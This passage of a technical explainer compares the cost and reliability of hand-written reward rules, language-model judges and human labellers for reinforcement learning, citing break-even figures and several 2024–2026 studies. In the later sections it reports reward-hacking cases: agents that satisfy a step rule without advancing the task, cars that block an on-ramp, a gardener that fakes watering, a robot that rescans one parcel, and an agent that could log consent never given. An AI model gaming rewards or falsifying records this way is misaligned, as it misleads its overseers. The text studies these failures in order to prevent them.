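Validation mostly cancels out of this formula because the same reference labels can test both the rules and the judge. If two experts each spend a minute on each of 500 test pairs, the labels take about 17 hours in total, or $1,700 at $100 an hour.

For the judge's cost per label, *SP^2DPO* (2026) lists the terms that determine what a judge costs on a benchmark, and they apply equally to training labels:

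$$v_{\text{judge}} = \frac{k\,\rho\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})}{10^6 \times u}$$

k is the number of calls per pair, ρ allows for retries, T is the number of tokens per call, and p is the price per million tokens. The extra term u is the share of pairs that get a usable label.

### A break-even example

Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour takes 40 hours to write and test the warehouse rule, for a total of $4,000. The judge reads 2,000 tokens per pair and writes 500. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so judging a pair costs $0.004 + $0.005 = $0.009.

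Assume also that the judge costs nothing to set up, the rule costs nothing to run, each pair takes one call, and the labels are equally good. The rule then becomes cheaper after 4,000/0.009, or about 444,000 pairs. Changing one assumption at a time, except where the table says otherwise, gives:

| Change to the example | Judge's cost per pair | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.009 | 444,000 pairs |
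| The judge's prompt takes 10 hours ($1,000) | $0.009 | 333,000 |
| The rule takes 10 hours instead of 40 | $0.009 | 111,000 |
| The judge writes 2,000 tokens instead of 500 | $0.024 | 167,000 |
| The judge sees both orders, and 37% of pairs are unusable | $0.029 | 140,000 |
| Every call includes a 20,000-token manual | $0.049 | 82,000 |
| The same manual, read from a cache | $0.011 | 364,000 |
| Batch processing, no manual | $0.0045 | 889,000 |
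| Claude Haiku 5.5, no manual | $0.00045 | 8.9 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with the manual, uncached | $0.00245 | 1.6 million |

The manual makes each call more than five times as expensive, but caching removes most of the increase. The provider keeps the processed manual and charges $0.10 per million tokens to reuse it. Storing it for five minutes costs five cents, so the developer should send the calls close together. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured a similar saving when a model explored a code repository and wrote grading criteria for each task. The median cost was $1.16 per task without caching, 4.6 times the cost with it.

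Batch processing halves the price for developers who can wait for the results. The smaller judge, Haiku, costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet. If Haiku is right on 70% of pairs and Sonnet on 90%, and their errors are random, Haiku needs four times as many labels to settle a close comparison but still costs only a fifth as much as Sonnet. The saving disappears if Haiku's errors are consistent.

The 40 hours is the least certain number in the example. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) states that hand-made rewards for exploration can require significant domain knowledge and "must be redone for each new task", but it doesn't give the number of hours this takes. A team's records from similar projects are a better guide than a round number. The estimate should include time for testing, since more than half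 of the participants in the grid-world study submitted a faulty reward after an hour's work.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the warehouse opens a second packing station. The rule counts scans only at the first one, so it treats robots that use the new station as idle, without raising an error. Someone has to notice the problem, change the rule and test it again. The judge may need only one more sentence in its prompt. But many of the old labels are now wrong, and the team has to pay the judge for new ones, whereas rerunning the rule costs almost nothing.

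The table below assumes that each version of the warehouse needs 300,000 new labels at $0.009 and that editing the judge's prompt costs $200.

| Total cost | Judge | Rule, $1,000 per edit | Rule, $4,000 per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | $2,700 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| After one change | $5,600 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| After two changes | $8,500 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

Each change costs the judge's team $2,900, so frequent changes favour the rule if editing it costs less than that, and the judge if editing the rule costs more. Edits are more likely to be cheap if sensor names and thresholds are in a settings file, separate from the rule's logic.

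A judge can also need upkeep when the environment stays the same. If the provider withdraws the model, the team has to test a replacement before mixing its labels with the old ones. Hosting an open-weight model avoids this.

### Labelling once

A long training run contains far more behaviour than anyone needs to label. The NetHack agents in *Motif* trained for two billion steps, and sending each step to a judge at the example's price of $0.009 would cost $18 million. Klissarov and colleagues needed only 500,000 labelled pairs, which would cost $4,500 at that price, because their reward model scored the agents' play. The team could reuse the reward model in later runs at no extra cost.

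The n in the formula is therefore the number of pairs needed to train the reward model, which is often far below the break-even point. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human labels per Atari game. The judge in the example would label that many pairs for about $50, while the rule would cost $4,000. Price alone would almost never justify a hand-written rule for a project of that size, so the rule would have to offer better labels, faster labels or a direct reward that needs no reward model.

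Labelling once works only while the labelled behaviour resembles what the policy does. If the policy changes enough to need 50,000 new labels in each of ten rounds, the total is 500,000 again.

Teams that run their own judge pay for computing time instead of tokens. Klissarov and colleagues give rough figures for labelling 100,000 pairs on Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs):

| Version of Llama 2 | GPU-hours per 100,000 pairs |
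|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 72 |
| 13 billion | 40 |
| 7 billion | 32 |

At the same rate, the largest model would need 360 GPU-hours for all 500,000 pairs, or 45 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. If a GPU-hour costs $1, each pair would cost $0.0007. The smallest model has a tenth of the parameters but still needs 44% as much time, and it produced less successful agents.

### Delay

Delay hardly matters for stored recordings, since they can be labelled overnight. During training, it can leave expensive GPUs idle.

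Zheng and colleagues had a language model label NetHack messages while the agent was playing, so they needed no stored dataset. During two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the agent's observations. A separate process collected the labels while the agent kept playing, and training ran at 80% to 95% of its normal speed. Waiting for a label on every observation would have taken about five and a half years at that labelling rate. The agents performed about as well as *Motif*'s.

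Other training methods need a score for each attempt before they can update the policy. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that adding a judge lengthened a run by 33%, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. The judge also occupied a fifth GPU, so total GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5.

Some of this waiting is avoidable. In *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge scored agents that operate a computer through its screen. Judging each attempt after it ended added 18.3 seconds per round of interaction, most of it spent waiting. Letting the judge work while other attempts were still running cut this to 7.9 seconds.

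Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) used training batches of 1,536 comparisons, and the judge's provider allowed 200 requests a minute. Sending every comparison would have taken about 7.7 minutes per batch, so the researchers sent only the uncertain ones. Over 500 batches, sending every comparison would take about 64 hours. If eight GPUs at $2 an hour each stood idle for that long, the delay would cost about $1,000 on top of the judge's tokens.

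Rules are usually faster than judges, but a rule that runs a large software test suite or replays a simulation may take longer.

### What projects have reported

Early studies compared the cost of language models with that of people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person, excluding the cost of training the annotators and setting up the model. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a model labelled nine answers to a prompt for 0.32 yuan, while three people labelling a single pair cost 6.3 yuan. Using several stages for problems with a definite answer raised the model's cost to 0.35 yuan and its accuracy on mathematics from 56% to 80%.

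Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of a preference label at about $1 or more from a human and less than a cent from a language model. Compared with human labels at $1 each, the warehouse rule would be cheaper after only 4,000 pairs.

The number of calls can matter more than the price of each one. Shen, Liu and colleagues (*MatrixReward*, 2026) trained a chat model by sampling eight answers to each request and having a judge compare every pair of answers on each of three to five criteria. One run of 480 steps used 0.86 million calls and 2.0 billion tokens. Scoring each answer separately would have used 0.06 million calls and 0.07 billion tokens. Even if every token were charged at Sonnet 5.5's input price, the pairwise run would cost $4,000 and separate scoring would cost $140.

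The pairwise run averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for the best method that scored answers separately. However, the same model judged the training and graded the benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. A version that asked about all the criteria in one call per pair needed roughly a quarter of the calls and scored 62.2.

Combining several criteria in one request reduces the number of requests much more than it reduces the cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), asking about each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. The extra cost may be worth paying, because Peng and colleagues' judges were less accurate when they assessed four or five criteria at once.

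The same work compared ordinary language-model judges with a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The judges cost 16, 54 and 182 times as much as the decision model. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet 5 judge costs $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 items, somewhat more than in the warehouse example, while a decision model costs $0.06 to $0.73.

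A team can also train its own small judge, which adds a fixed cost but lowers the cost per label. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the computing cost of training an 8-billion-parameter judge at about $690, or $340 in computing and fees if the judge first learns from a stronger model's examples. For $690, a team could buy about 77,000 labels from Sonnet 5.5 at $0.009 each. *RubriX* (2026) trained a judge in 2.8 hours on one GPU. That judge took about 28 milliseconds per judgment on criteria it had already processed, or about four hours for 500,000 judgments. None of these figures includes staff time or the cost of collecting training data.

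### When cheap labels are expensive

Labels can be a small part of the total cost. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) spent $180 on having language models write and check about 9,000 research questions with grading criteria. Training an agent on them brought the total to about $1,700, nearly all of it for GPUs. The agent matched DR Tulu, an earlier system that *DEEPRUBRIC* estimates cost at least $30,000, and needed 71,680 attempts in training instead of 486,400. *DEEPRUBRIC* credits its better criteria for the difference, although the two systems were also trained with different search tools. If the criteria explain even part of the difference, spending more on good labels can save far more on training.

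*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* gives an example of the opposite mistake. It trained agents on household tasks in a text-based environment and tested them in unfamiliar rooms:

| Feedback on each step | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|
| None, only the final outcome | 26.4% |
| A simple rule | 5.2% |
| A decision model | 82.9% |

The rule gave no credit to steps that were invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and full credit to all others. The agents learned to look around and check what they were carrying, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. The rule's labels were almost free, while the decision model's cost about $0.12 per training iteration, or roughly $7 for all 60. Each result comes from a single run. A team that spent 40 hours on its rule would probably have noticed this loophole.

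## Dividing the work between rules, judges and people

Most labelling tasks can be split between a rule and a judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but someone has to judge whether the conflict was material.

If a developer gives both questions to a judge, the project pays for model calls to compare dates. Giving both to a program is worse, because a program that looks for any mention of a conflict will approve every disclosure that contains one, and those approvals will look just like its verdicts on deadlines.

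### Can a language model sort the criteria?

An obvious shortcut is to ask a language model which criteria a program can check. Rhodes tested this on 832 predicates, each a single condition taken from a rule. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each decided whether a fixed procedure could settle the predicate or whether it needed judgment. Apart from 328 synthetic predicates, the results were:

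| Source of the predicates | Number | Kappa between pairs of models | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two public benchmarks with clear answers | 200 | 0.92 to 0.99 | Very few |
| The EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers | 231 | 0.20 to 0.50 | Two models trusted programs too much and two too little |
| Rules for a deployed credit agent | 73 | 0.38 to 0.64 | All four trusted programs too much |

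GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models on regulatory text, where it wrongly assigned only 1% of the judgment predicates to a program. On the credit agent's rules it wrongly assigned 71%, more than any of the others. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious on one kind of text will be cautious on another. Rhodes suggests that models misjudge the agent's rules because the rules name fields such as `customer_consent_logged`, which make a question about consent look like a simple lookup.

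More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. With a decision procedure and worked examples in the prompt, the models agreed unanimously on 71 regulatory predicates that had previously divided them, but only 57.7% of those answers were right. Always answering "a program can settle it" would have been right for 74.6% of the predicates.

### Testing the check instead of asking about it

Rhodes's remedy, COVER, uses the models' opinions only to choose which predicates to try first. It then produces a check for each predicate, made up of a list of facts to read from the record and a rule that combines them. The check has to pass four tests:

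- It does more than repeat the question. A check whose only input is "was the disclosure adequate?" leaves the judgment to whatever fills in that fact.
- It reads only fields that the agent cannot write.
- Its verdict responds when someone changes one of those fields.
- Its verdict stays the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning.

If a check fails any test, the predicate goes to a judge. The second test rules out a check that reads `customer_consent_logged`, because the agent fills in that field and could record consent the customer never gave. For the same reason, the warehouse rule counts scans rather than the robot's own messages.

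Rhodes first tried a simpler test, which admitted a check if it agreed with a reference judge. Among predicates on which the judge's verdict varied from case to case, a program could settle 66.7% of those the test admitted, barely more than the 62.2% it could settle among all such predicates. A check can reproduce a judge's verdicts, including the mistakes, without settling the question.

Rhodes then compared COVER's tests with a unanimous vote of the four models on the credit agent's 73 predicates, of which 24 needed judgment. The last column is a calculation:

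| Method | Admitted | Wrongly admitted | Expected errors if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote | 41 | 7 | 13.5 |
| COVER's tests | 20 | 3 | 6.6 |

Both methods made about half as many errors as a random selection of the same size. COVER let through fewer errors mainly because it admitted fewer predicates. Rhodes acknowledges that COVER missed its target, which was to beat the vote's precision while automating a similar amount of work.

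The tests can also miss judgments hidden in a check's inputs. One check used the fact "the agent gave restructuring advice", which a language model had to fill in from the conversation. The model gave the same answer on every attempt, so the check looked stable, but deciding what counts as advice is a judgment. Rules that run on model-assigned attributes, like those in Symbolic Preference Labeling, can hide judgments in the same way. A check can also cover only part of its rule. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and its check tested only one.

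These results are preliminary. Rhodes, the sole author, works at a company, Confidential Core AI. A language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. The figures for the credit agent's rules come from only 24 judgment predicates, 20 of them from rules marked as needing both a program and a judge. When a person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules instead, the models again agreed poorly with each other, but all four now assigned too few rules to programs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the one reasoning model Rhodes added was small, so today's best models may sort criteria better.

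Rhodes addresses agents that must obey thousands of rules written by outsiders. A team that produces preference labels usually writes its own criteria, perhaps a few dozen, and people can sort those by hand in an afternoon. The tests are still useful for checking the resulting programs. Splitting mixed criteria before sorting them also helps, as with the deadline and the material conflict.

### A cheap labeller that asks for help

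Once a team knows which questions need judgment, it can have a faster, less reliable model answer most of them and send the difficult ones to a slower, more reliable labeller. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called ROVED, for simulated robot arms. The faster labeller is an embedding model, which measures how closely a picture matches a sentence such as "open the door". The more reliable labeller, called the oracle, can be a person or a large model.

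Training starts with 250 labels from the oracle. The system then repeats these steps:

1. The embedding model scores every picture in two segments and prefers the segment with the higher total.
2. The software compares this label with the prediction of the reward model.
3. If they roughly agree, the software accepts the label. If the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.1%, the software reverses it.
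4. The pairs in between count as uncertain. The software sends some of them to the oracle, up to 32 for every 128 new pairs.
5. The reward model trains on all the labels, and the oracle's answers also fine-tune a few layers added to the embedding model.

On eight tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE, a standard method that gets every label from the oracle. ROVED used about half as many oracle labels on most tasks and a fifth as many for opening a drawer. An embedding model that had already adapted to one task needed fewer oracle labels for a related one. In the best case, 2,500 oracle labels were as effective as 25,000. When Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the oracle, ROVED halved the number of queries to it. Each query took about five seconds, while the embedding model took less than a hundredth of a second.

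The embedding models had no meaningful success on their own, so the oracle's labels were essential. Sending the oracle the uncertain pairs also worked better than sending it random ones. The paper doesn't identify the oracle in the main experiments, but the oracle was probably a program, since PEBBLE used up to 30,000 labels. People make mistakes too, particularly on difficult pairs, so the savings with human labellers could be smaller.

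This arrangement fails when a labeller is confidently wrong, because it doesn't escalate the comparison, and a judge that lacks context is likely to make this kind of error. Suppose a cheap judge in the warehouse receives data on deliveries but not collisions, and segment A has one more delivery than segment B but also a collision. The judge picks A, and nothing in its input suggests that the choice is difficult. The support-desk judge in Mohammadi's experiment had the same problem, because a refund issued without an eligibility check still produced a good reply.

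ROVED doesn't rely on the labeller's own confidence, which helps a little. If the first 250 oracle labels teach the reward model that collisions are bad, its prediction for A and B will differ from the cheap judge's label, and the software may consult the oracle. But it can still miss rare problems. If a robot touches a worker in one pair out of 1,000, the first 250 labels have a 78% chance of including no such pair. The reward model then learns mainly from the cheap judge, so the two agree and the software never asks the oracle about the pairs where the robot touches a worker. The software may even reverse a correct label, as the filter by Cheng and colleagues could.

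A developer can reduce this risk by sending the oracle a random sample of the pairs that the system considers settled. If 5% of the accepted labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Known rare dangers need a separate sample, because 60 random pairs would probably miss them too.

### Rules for hard constraints, a judge for the rest

A team can also divide the work by type of question. For a pair of warehouse segments, the procedure might be:

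1. A program checks both segments for collisions.
2. If only one contains a collision, the program prefers the other.
3. If both do, the program abstains.
4. If neither does, a judge compares them on the remaining criteria, such as whether the robot drove considerately.

The program ranks B above A without calling the judge, so a persuasive explanation in the robot's log can't lead the judge to excuse a collision. The drawback is that the judge never sees the pairs that the program settles. If a passing forklift shakes a shelf and triggers its sensor, the program will penalize a robot that didn't hit the shelf, and nobody will notice.

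*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a softer version of this arrangement that OpenAI used for chat models. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used it since the launch of GPT-4. One reason for the method was that human labellers filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some labellers favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users outside the US.

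People first decide which requests the model should refuse, which it should decline with more sympathy, and which it should answer. They then break each kind of response into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula adds the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

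$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here φᵢ is usually one of these probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 6 points and a polite refusal 1. If the rules contribute −3 and +1, the totals are 3 and 2, so the dangerous answer scores higher despite breaking the rules. Doubling the weights changes the totals to 0 and 3, so the refusal scores higher.

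Mu and colleagues therefore fitted the weights to synthetic answers whose correct ranking they knew. For a request that the model should refuse, these might include a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer containing the forbidden material. They also labelled 518 answers by hand to improve the grader's prompts. The grader's average accuracy on the statements rose from 43.8% with the smallest model to 93.6% with the largest.

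The rule-based method had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels. This score is high only if a model is both safe and useful. A model trained only to be helpful already scored 95.8, so avoiding needless refusals accounted for much of the rule-based method's advantage over human labels.

Errors can go unnoticed here because the two scores are added together. The weights rank the synthetic answers correctly, but during training the policy may produce a forbidden answer that the helpfulness model scores much higher than any of them. The rules would still lower that answer's score, but not by enough. Testing each reward separately would miss this, as it would have missed the NetHack agent's trick with the Oracle. OpenAI also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases. It suggests combining the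 rules with human feedback, which also suits qualities such as the coherence of an essay.

### A language model drafts the rules

People still had to write OpenAI's statements. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) also added a rule-based score to a reward model's score, but derived the rules from existing preference labels. DeepSeek-R1 was given pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and explained why it was better. It then turned its reasoning into rules and merged the duplicates, which left 1% to 2% of the original number. During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, checked each new answer against every rule, and the share of rules satisfied became part of the reward.

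Few of the rules could run as code, so this is less like a rule-based oracle than it sounds. One rule reads "Balance thoroughness with brevity to prevent information overload while ensuring clarity." When the researchers asked Llama the same question about a rule 100 times with random sampling, about one answer in six differed from the majority.

In a length-adjusted comparison with GPT-4's answers, the trained model won 21.6% of the time and the best alternative won 16.8%. But the researchers had also told the checker to accept only concise answers. Without that instruction, the trained model's win rate was 16.5%, so the extracted rules alone don't seem to explain the improvement.

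The method produces rules that fit whatever labels it receives, even if the labels are wrong. If labellers consistently favoured long answers, DeepSeek-R1 could easily produce a sensible-looking rule about thoroughness, and the rule would agree well with the labels it came from. Someone should compare the rules with the team's actual goals and with labels from a different source. They should also look for missing rules, because an important exception may appear in only one or two examples. Wang and Xiong used just 256 examples from their main dataset.

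A language model can also write the reward as code and improve it after people watch the results. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, did this for simulated robots:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the environment's code and writes six reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent with each function and records a video of it.
3. A person picks the best and worst videos.
4. GPT-4 receives the two matching functions, along with records of how training went, and writes six more.

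After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, so five rounds take 45. The final choice takes four more, for a total of 49. Older methods learn a reward model from scratch, and Yu and colleagues gave them up to 15,000 comparisons. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Best older method | GPT-4's functions without feedback | ICPL, simulated preferences | ICPL, human preferences |
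|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| ShadowHand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| AllegroHand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Most of the advantage over older methods came from having a language model write the reward, since 30 reward functions written without any feedback already matched or beat the older methods on all five tasks. Human preferences then added 19% on Ant and 13% on ShadowHand, but only about 1% on Humanoid and AllegroHand. The scores also make ICPL look better than it is, because each is the best of 150 trained agents, 30 in each of five repeats, though Yu and colleagues report that ICPL's average scores also beat the older methods.

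Human feedback may matter more when the goal is hard to write down. In one experiment, the goal was a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". Early reward functions produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After human feedback, it bent its body and jumped with both legs. A clear majority of volunteers preferred this jump to one produced without feedback.

The main weakness of this feedback is that people can't judge what the video doesn't show. The researchers left a robot dog out of the human trials because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was following its commands. People could easily have picked a smooth walk in the wrong direction, and GPT-4 would then have tried to produce more of it. They would have the same trouble spotting a robot that strains its motors. It would help to display the command, measured speed and torque beside each video,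 and to have an engineer read the final function, since it is ordinary code.

### People repair a faulty rule

A team that finds a loophole in its hand-written reward may not want to start over. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes keeping the original reward and learning a correction from preferences. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with an agent trained on the faulty reward and a reference policy, which can be an older system or a simple one that behaves acceptably. People compare the behavior of the two, and the method fits the correction to their choices and retrains the agent on the corrected reward.

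The warehouse robot that carries one parcel past the scanner five times earns 44 points under the original weighted sum. Suppose the reference policy produces segment B, which has two real deliveries and earns 14.5, and a person prefers B. The correction could match that preference by adding 35 points to B or by taking 35 from the robot that repeats its scans, but adding points to B would reward ordinary behaviour for no good reason.

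The training loss therefore favours the deduction. If g is the total correction for a trajectory, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\text{mean}_{\text{right}}\left(g_1^2 + g_2^2\right) + \lambda_2\,\text{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\left(g_{\text{preferred}}^2\right)$$

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss. The λ₁ term applies to pairs that the original reward ranked correctly and discourages changes to either trajectory's reward. The λ₂ term applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly and discourages changes to the better trajectory's reward, so most of the correction is made to the worse one's. Both weights shrink over time so that the preferences can eventually override these assumptions.

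Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks whose rewards were known to lead to unwanted behaviour. In one, the reward was the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp so that no other cars could join and slow the traffic. In another, a gardening agent could make its tomatoes look watered without watering them. The other two tasks were setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a simulated patient.

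Within the budgets tested, the repaired rewards did at least as well as every alternative on all four tasks, including learning a reward from scratch. After two rounds of repair, they did clearly better on every task except traffic, where they matched learning from scratch. The final agents also outperformed the reference policies, so the reference doesn't have to be very good. However, each result averages only three runs, and on the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse.

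The researchers generated the preferences from each task's true reward, which a real team wouldn't have, instead of collecting them from people. Each preference was between two complete trajectories, and on the insulin task a trajectory lasted 5,760 steps. People would probably need summaries to compare trajectories that long, and the summaries could leave out the fault the team is trying to fix.

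Some faults can also survive because the original reward ranks a pair correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot makes one delivery, uses 40 units of energy and knocks over a worker. The warehouse formula gives it 6 points and segment B 14.5, so it correctly ranks B higher. But the formula counts only deliveries, shelf collisions and energy, and the λ₁ term discourages any new penalty for hitting the worker. The fault will show up only when someone compares B with a robot that hits a worker and still scores higher. Even then, the correction can't learn to penalise contact with people if the records contain nothing about it.

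The correction is a neural network, so the repaired reward is harder to read than the original. An engineer can recover some of the lost clarity by listing the events with the largest corrections. If most of them are repeated scans of the same parcel, the engineer can change the rule to count each parcel once, then check whether the new rule still needs the network.
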